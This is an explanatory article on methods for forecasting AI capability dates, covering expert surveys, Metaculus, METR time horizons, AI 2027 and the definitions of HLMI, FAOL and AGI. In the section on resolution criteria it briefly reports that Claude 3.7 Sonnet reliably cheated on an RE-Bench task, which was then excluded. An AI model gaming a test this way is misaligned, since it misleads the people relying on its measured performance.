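# Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability: surveys, trend extrapolation and scenarios

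## What a forecast of AI capability dates is, and how such forecasts are made

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) first reaches a stated capability. The capability can be fairly narrow, such as writing software without human engineers, or broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Officials, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare.

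Forecasts available in 2026 differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs gives 2050. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, got two different dates from its newest survey: 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports both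 dates and says the survey was conducted in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results.

Averaging these dates would be a mistake. Some of the spread is real disagreement about the future, but much of it arises because forecasters predict different events, attach different conditions, or report different points on a probability distribution. A reader can account for most of these differences before deciding which forecast to believe.

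### The forecast as a curve

For any year *t*, let F(*t*) be the probability that the event has happened by the end of that year. F never falls, so it is called a cumulative curve. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. The wider the gap between the quartiles, the less sure the forecaster is. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 while one has quartiles of 2037 and 2043 and the other has 2030 and 2090, and their forecasts would lead to very different advice for somebody preparing for an early arrival. Hassabis's "could arrive by 2028" does not give even one point on a curve, because it is compatible with a probability of 20% or of 70%.

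The panel's figure of 2050 is a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated assumption holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how panellists answered in two steps in April and May 2026. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median expert's answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall probability for that date.

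| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall curve climbs evenly between 2050 and 2065, it crosses 50% in about 2057 or 2058, some seven years after the headline median. (The sum is approximate. The 80% and the three dates are medians across panellists, one question at a time, and no single panellist need hold this exact curve.)

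Other forecasts depend on conditions that are easier to overlook. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, gives its dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. For anyone who thinks a war or a deliberate slowdown is likely, both sets of dates are too early.

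In this literature, "median" can also refer to two different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked each respondent for the year in which their probability would reach 50%, which is the median of that person's curve. The median of those years across respondents was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean substantially. At the 90% mark, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" instead of giving a year. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both the mean and the median, so their 90% date of 2075 omits the most doubtful sixth of the sample.

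Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of forty milestones a 25% chance of arriving by some date. If about ten arrive on time, the forecaster is calibrated at that level; if twenty-five do, the forecaster expected progress to be too slow. Nobody can run this test on the date of AGI, which happens once at most. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't, but that doesn't show they were poorly calibrated, because events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Evidence on calibration has to come from nearer questions, where scoring rules can measure a forecaster's record, and skill there may not carry over to a question decades out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months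 of progress and found that AI experts, the public and, most of all, expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

### Four ways of getting to a date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, is a useful overview of the methods. It covers surveys, crowd forecasts, trend extrapolation, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the text, and say that every author reviewed every reference, partly with the help of language models. The review still contains some errors. It describes the results of Grace and colleagues, who asked about every task, using Müller and Bostrom's wording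 about machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. It also says the "full automation of labor" estimate requires economic deployment, although respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Its figures are worth checking against the original works before repeating them.

One way to forecast AI capabilities is to ask people. A survey team describes an event, asks each person for a few probabilities or years, fits a curve to each person's answers and merges the curves. Grace and colleagues collected three year-probability pairs per respondent and fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves with a long right tail) to each set. Averaging the curves of the 1,714 people who answered the question about all tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other teams ask superforecasters, people with high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting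 tournaments, or accept forecasts from anyone who takes part on a site such as Metaculus. The method works for any event that someone can put into words, including events that no instrument can yet measure. The results are still opinions, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill at forecasting.

**Trend extrapolation** extends a series of past measurements to find the date when it would reach a chosen level. Many of these series come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, so that anyone can use them to compare AI models. Scores on a benchmark can rise until there is little room for the trend to continue. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the level of human experts.

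METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures AI capability in units of human working time. It times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI takes, and AI models usually finish them several times faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time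 on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) puts the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the tasks involved operating a computer by sight.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A doubling time can be used to calculate a date. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so applying the seven-month figure to the 80% horizon seems fair. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, and reaching 8 hours takes log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings. At seven months each,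 that is 17 months, or September 2027. At four months each, a rate that some forecasters now prefer, it is February 2027. Yet the median expert on the panel gave 2030 for the same 8-hour mark and the median superforecaster gave 2028, so the panellists either expected a slowdown or had not done this calculation.

**Simulating from a trend to a date.** An 8-hour software task is a long way from AGI, so a forecaster who wants to date AGI needs assumptions beyond the measured trend. A simulation makes those assumptions explicit. The modeller starts with the trend and adds ranges for quantities that nobody has measured, such as how long a time horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers, or how much AI would speed up AI research. The modeller then runs the model many times with values from those ranges and counts the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived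 by each year. Those shares form a full cumulative curve.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, show how changing the inputs changes the forecast. They forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new data. He had also cut the 80% time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The second revision is a judgment much like a survey answer, but a critic can find it, change it and rerun the forecast.

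A scenario is a dated, causally connected account of one possible future. The writer combines trends and model results with guesses about how companies and governments will react, and produces a story without a probability distribution. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Detail makes any one story improbable: ten linked steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, all come true only about 35% of the time. The year in a scenario's title is therefore not a median forecast, and readers who treat it as one will misjudge the writers. The detail does commit the writers to an order of events, which anyone can check as the months pass. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted.

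### From conference polls to standing panels

Müller and Bostrom trace polls on AI timelines to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at adult human level. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

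Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–2013 is the usual starting point for modern comparisons. They approached 549 people, and 170 replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 were among the most-cited AI authors, while 72 came from a conference devoted to building general intelligence. The mix mattered because the conference group's median forecast was 2040 and the most-cited authors' was 2050. AI Impacts later surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues, starting with the 352 respondents of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey, also of AI and machine-learning researchers.

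| Asked in | Event, in short | 50% year | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2013 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
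| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | As in 2016 | 2042 | Portfolio |

AI Impacts set a much higher bar and asked different people, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic. The rows with identical wording are comparable. In those rows, the forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and five more years earlier by the end of 2024.

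Forecasters developed other methods alongside the surveys. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Sarma and colleagues report that her median forecast was around 2050. That year, the Metaculus median was about 50 years away. It has dropped steeply since, although 80,000 Hours notes that it rose by two years in the year to February 2026.

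Three projects from 2025 shaped the current debate. METR published its time horizon paper in March, AI 2027 followed in April, and in June the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 figure. LEAP surveys the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, so it can track who changes their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves.

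Surveys, markets and models are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they argue that the shared move they see towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. Kokotajlo and colleagues call METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on when coding will be automated, and LEAP's panellists forecast the same trend. Eli Lifland, a leader of the superforecasting team Samotsvety, also worked on AI 2027 and its model. When one measurement surprises everybody, all of these forecasts can move together, and much of their apparent agreement then comes from that one measurement.

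## Defining the event to be forecast

The AI Impacts surveys cover two events that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is about every occupation. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

The change of wording moved the date by 69 years. A change of forecasters usually moves it far less. When the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters a single definition of AGI in 2026, their medians were 2050 and 2047. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors and the enthusiasts for general intelligence were ten years apart. (Individuals differ much more than groups do, so the comparison holds only for group medians.)

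### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, with good reason. If a job consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so FAOL could come earlier than HLMI but not later. Yet in the 2023 survey, HLMI reaches a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL has a 10% chance by 2037 and doesn't reach 50% until 2116. The gap also appears in other years. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey, and it is 56 years based on the dates that Portfolio reports for December 2024.

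Respondents may not see a job as a set of tasks. Someone picturing a surgeon's job may include deciding what to do next and combining the tasks, which the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that participants may think of the two events as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

The order of the questions could also matter. Before answering the FAOL question, its 774 respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question, and the HLMI respondents did not. If this explains the gap, the HLMI date may be too early, because people who picture "every task" without looking for the hardest ones will tend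 to underestimate how long automation will take.

Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which could produce a gap even among perfectly consistent forecasters. But respondents would have to think disruption very likely to produce a gap this wide. If the HLMI curve reached 80% by 2116, for example, they would have to assign a 37.5% chance to a disruption that delays automation beyond 2116 to bring FAOL down to 50% in that year (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

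Some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so the data doesn't show that any single AI researcher holds contradictory beliefs. To find out whether any do, a survey team would have to ask the same people both questions, in random order, with and without the preceding questions about occupations.

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap", and add that it would be a framing effect insofar as the two questions concern the same event. They also made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their own field had covered during their time in it, then extrapolating from that pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because it concerns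 a typical field, and machines can't do everything until the slowest field reaches human level. Question order and the switch from tasks to occupations seem the most likely explanations for the gap, but the published results can't separate their effects.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the survey's answer as 2047 or 2116, "depending on the definition". This is too generous to the survey, because the definitions barely differ and the answers are decades apart. Readers could correct for a real difference in definition, but here either date quoted alone misreports what the researchers think. The two dates have not always moved in the same direction, either. Sarma and colleagues argue that the direction of change is robust because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but from 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years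 later.

### Six events that forecasters have dated

Other published dates are for different events. Metaculus has two AGI questions. The easier one, often called the weak AGI question, appeared under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, although according to its text the bar is somewhat lower than in a related question. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a prediction market, includes the full criteria. Both Metaculus questions require a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

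AI 2027 depends on a narrower event, the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines such a coder by what an AI company could do with 5% of its computing budget.

| Event | Key wording | Physical work | Cost | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Below human cost | No: "feasibility, not adoption" |
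| FAOL | "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", with better results and at lower cost than people | Yes | Below human cost | No |
| LEAP's AGI (2026) | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | No | At most 5 times human cost | Must be commercially available |
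| Metaculus, weak AGI | A "single unified software system" that passes a Turing test fit for the Loebner Silver Prize, scores 90% on Winograd problems (common-sense pronoun puzzles), reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No | No limit | Public description only |
| Metaculus, general AI | A unified system that passes a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", assembles a model car, gets "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy" on a broad knowledge exam, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer | One task: the model car | No limit | Public description only |
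| Superhuman coder | "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers", each doing AI-research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer | No | 5% of the company's computing budget | No: internal use counts |

An AI could be on general sale and beat leading professionals at all office work, but cost twice as much as they do and be unable to control a robot. It would meet LEAP's definition but not those of HLMI and FAOL, which it would fail on both cost and physical work. It would also fail Metaculus's harder question because it couldn't build the model car. Forecasters who agreed on when this AI would appear could still publish very different dates for "AGI".

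When a definition combines several requirements, the event happens only once the last one is met, so Metaculus's harder question is partly a forecast about robotics. The word "every" has the same effect in HLMI, since one task that is hard to automate can delay the event for decades. LEAP's 90% threshold removes much of that problem. Most of Metaculus's tests are short, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to run a project for three months. Sarma and colleagues think that narrow, checkable criteria like these probably give earlier dates than the broader definitions in expert surveys.

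The definition of a superhuman coder requires a very large amount of labour, but only in coding. Thirty times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, would supply 900 times the engineers' coding labour, even if every engineer were as good as the best one. The definition covers tasks such as implementing an experiment, but not deciding which experiments to run. Critics and supporters can easily drop that limit when they paraphrase. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* describes the superhuman coder as an AI that can do "the job of an AI researcher", which is broader and harder to achieve.

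Definitions can shift within one publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of its 2026 results, the main text uses the 90th-percentile standard shown in the table, but a footnote describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard requires higher quality and sets no cost limit. Anyone who quotes the panel's 2050 date should state the standard that goes with it.

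### Capability, deployment and social effect

The table's last column matters because an AI can exist long before many people use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; deployment, when the ability is built into widely used products and workflows; and social effect, when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, security or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 can therefore both be right.

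The length of each stage also has to be forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. They also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that capable AI could help with its own deployment. For a coding AI inside an AI company, the lag could be very short. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the gap between internal and public availability at 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months.

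All six events in the table belong mainly to the capability stage, although LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to be on sale. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about social effect, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The median expert's overall probability of AGI by 2039 was about 20%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some panellists expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the panel's definition of AGI.

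The right stage to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Someone planning safeguards against dangerous AI needs the capability date, because a system can do harm before it has many users. A ministry planning to retrain workers needs the date of the social effect, because a capability forecast could lead it to act decades early.

### Writing criteria that can settle the question

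Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding how a forecast turned out. To make a checkable question from the claim that AI will soon do a day's programming, a writer has to name the tasks, the success rate, the deadline and the published source that will be used to judge the result. The writer also has to say whether unreleased systems qualify, how much they may spend, who settles disputes, and what happens if the source disappears.

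Lifland and Jurkovic carefully defined what it would mean for AI to master RE-Bench, a set of AI-research engineering tasks. The estimated ceilings of the tasks averaged 1.67, but they set the required score at 1.5, which they could be more confident was attainable and which beats about 95% of human attempts. They also required the AI to cost no more per task than a person. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reliably cheated on it.

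Small details in a criterion can decide the outcome. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people who spent five minutes talking with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time. This result wouldn't satisfy Metaculus's harder question, which requires two hours and judges who actively try to expose the machine.

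The rule for resolving a question matters as much as the test it specifies. Metaculus can resolve its harder question on a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The second route lets a company with a commercial interest settle the question, and forecasters who expect premature claims should allow for that. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the question is resolved later, so people may still be forecasting an event that has already happened.

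Precise criteria don't remove judgment about what a measurement means. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on the definition of a superhuman coder and both used METR's time horizon to forecast it. Lifland thought it would take a horizon of 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would do. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or about 6.3 doublings. At their estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, that is a difference of 28 months on a steady trend. (Their simulation also let growth speed up, and both got a median of 2027.)

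### How criteria fail

The most common failure is saturation, when scores on a benchmark get so close to the maximum that they can barely rise further. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This is a serious problem for questions with a horizon of ten or twenty years, because a question with a low threshold resolves long before the event its writer had in mind.

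A measure can also prove defective. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to test whether AI can fix real software faults, and companies soon reported scores on it with each new model. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions, according to the post's Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

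The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the audit found at least 82 faulty ones, about 16% of the set. A model that failed all of those and solved every other task would score roughly 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which a forecaster could easily have read as a slowdown in AI. If a forecasting question asked when a model would reach 90%, that model would have to pass at least 32 tasks with faulty tests, perhaps because it had seen the original fixes in training. In that case, the question would reward forecasters for predicting leaked answers.

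Sometimes the measure a question relies on is discontinued before the question resolves. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. One question, which also appears as Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, asked whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" persuasion score, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. OpenAI then revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it rated dangerous capabilities, and removed persuasion. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the revision also made it impossible to resolve a question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. A void question can't be used to measure accuracy, because someone who gave 15% and someone who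 gave 80% get the same result. A fallback clause would have helped, such as one that let a named panel decide if OpenAI stopped publishing the score.

LEAP settles some questions by intersubjective resolution, which means that the answer is whatever the panellists later say. On one such question, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The correction, recorded in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), was that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that rapid progress best described the world. These claims differ because an expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

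### A checklist for comparing two dates

The superforecasters' date for AGI and the date Grace and colleagues reported for HLMI are both 2047, but the questions below show why this isn't agreement. If two forecasts differ on any of the first five questions, their dates are for different events. Differences on the last three can lead to different dates even when the event is the same.

1. Does the event include physical work? HLMI does, and LEAP's AGI doesn't.
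2. How many tasks must the AI do, and whom must it beat? For HLMI it must beat human workers at every task. For LEAP it must beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation.
3. What may it cost? HLMI has to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows five times the human cost.
4. Must the AI be feasible, on sale, or already changing the economy? Feasibility is enough for HLMI, but LEAP's AGI must be on sale.
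5. Who decides that the event has happened? More than half of the LEAP panel must agree that AGI exists. Grace and colleagues named no judge for HLMI.
6. What does the forecast assume? The HLMI date assumes no major disruption to science, and the LEAP date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100.
7. What had the forecasters just been thinking about? The occupations that came before the FAOL question may have moved its date by decades.
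8. When did the forecasters answer, and which point on the curve is the date? Both are 50% dates, but the HLMI respondents answered in October 2023 and the superforecasters in April and May 2026.

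## Choosing forecasters and asking them for probabilities

After defining an event, a survey team has to choose forecasters and decide what form their answers should take. Both choices change the resulting date. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different answer forms for the same event, HLMI, and the form alone moved the 50% date by 17 years.

### Who gets asked

AI Impacts finds forecasters through their published papers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and got answers from 2,778, or 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and got 738 answers, a response rate of 17%. Adding venues probably doesn't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years between the two surveys, because in 2023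 the researchers from the original two conferences answered much like everybody else.

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but it leaves the opinions of the other 85% unknown. If those people would have put HLMI ten years later on average than the respondents did, the average for everyone invited would be 8.5 years later than the survey's. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views would have less reason to take part than if the invitation had been more specific. They also tested offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they made the offer to everybody.

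Afterwards they looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These differences in response rate bias the date only if the people who didn't answer hold different views. HLMI forecasts didn't differ significantly by citation count, but they did by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If a third of the invitees belonged to that group and answered at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 28% of respondents instead of 33%, and the mean date would be about seven months too late.

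Interest in the subject is harder to check. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that people with an ideological stake didn't dominate the sample. But those percentages count only the top answer. In their breakdown by amount of thought, 1,113 respondents, or 40% of the whole sample, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts. This doesn't prove bias, since AI researchers in general may have thought about them just as much, but it makes the low percentages weaker evidence against bias.

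The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP around prominence. It wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the full lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one of the first three surveys. That is 7%, or half the AI Impacts rate, for a much larger commitment. The rate was about 11% among policy researchers and 3.5% in industry. (The panel's total of 339 experts is higher than 280, apparently because it also includes people whom other invitees recommended.)

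Some groups were much more willing to join than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from advanced AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the invitees on several traits at once. Weighting brought the shares to 12% for effective altruists and 16% for laboratory employees, and barely changed the headline results. Such a small change is plausible, because if effective altruists gave dates ten years earlier than everyone else, halving their share from 28% to 14% would move the mean date by only 1.4 years.

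Weighting can't recover the views of people who didn't answer. It counts the answers of the laboratory employees who did respond more heavily, on the assumption that their colleagues agree with them. In both AI Impacts and LEAP, industry researchers were among the least willing to answer. They are the people most likely to have seen unreleased systems, but they may also have a financial interest in optimism, so it's hard to say whether their absence makes the published dates more or less accurate.

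The type of expertise seems to matter little. *Introducing LEAP* reports that comparisons between the four expert groups produced statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 cases, when chance alone would produce about 20. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, modest differences could go unnoticed, but a panel of only economists would probably have given broadly similar forecasts.

LEAP's other two groups are superforecasters and members of the public. The institute invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, so non-response is a minor worry. Most had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to AI. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had been unusually diligent participants in earlier studies. The institute weights them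 to match the US population by age, income, party and other traits, but not by diligence.

Open platforms such as Metaculus let forecasters choose the questions that interest them. They have no list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare the people who answered with those who didn't. Yarrow Bouchard argues in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that Metaculus draws heavily on communities where belief in near-term AGI is strong. The platforms' advantage is speed, since anyone can follow the forecasts as they change. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But the median can fall because forecasters change their minds or because people who expect earlier dates join, and the published curve doesn't separate the two.

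A fixed panel lets researchers compare each person's answers over time. In Wave 8 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question from the first survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. It can compare old and new answers only for people who stay on the panel, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% in the third.

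Nobody samples the heads of AI companies. They make statements when they choose, to audiences that include investors and regulators. *Introducing LEAP* collects several. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The institute summarises the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. That range doesn't fit its own quotation from Demis Hassabis, who in August 2025 said five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. (He has since moved to 2028 or 2029.) Todd found that company leaders came closer than experts to what happened over a recent 18 months, which is a reason to listen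 to them. But hardly any of their statements here includes a probability, and a phrase like "increasingly likely" can't be converted into one for a given year.

| Pool | How people get in | Size | Main selection problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published at a leading AI venue in 2022 | 2,778 | 85% didn't answer; industry under-represented |
| LEAP experts | Prominence in one of four fields, or recommendation | 339 | About 93% of those listed didn't take part; laboratory staff under-represented |
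| LEAP superforecasters | Accuracy on earlier, mostly geopolitical questions | 60 | Skill may not carry over to AI |
| LEAP public | Took part in earlier studies | 1,400 | Unusually diligent people |
| Metaculus | Anyone who signs up | Varies by question | No way to know who is missing |
| Company leaders | Choose to speak | A handful | Commercial interest; usually no probability |

### Two ways to ask for a curve

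Surveys usually ask for a few points on each person's curve, in one of two formats. With fixed years, respondents give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. With fixed probabilities, they say how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

A survey can fix the years and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for years. A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve in both formats. For example, if she thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching a capability within 20 years, she would answer 50% when asked about 20 years, and 20 years when asked about 50%. If large groups of respondents are randomly assigned different formats and produce different curves, the gap must come from the format.

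Grace and colleagues ran this comparison by assigning half of their respondents to each format for the whole survey. The date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is not specific to one sample, but nobody knows which format is more accurate.

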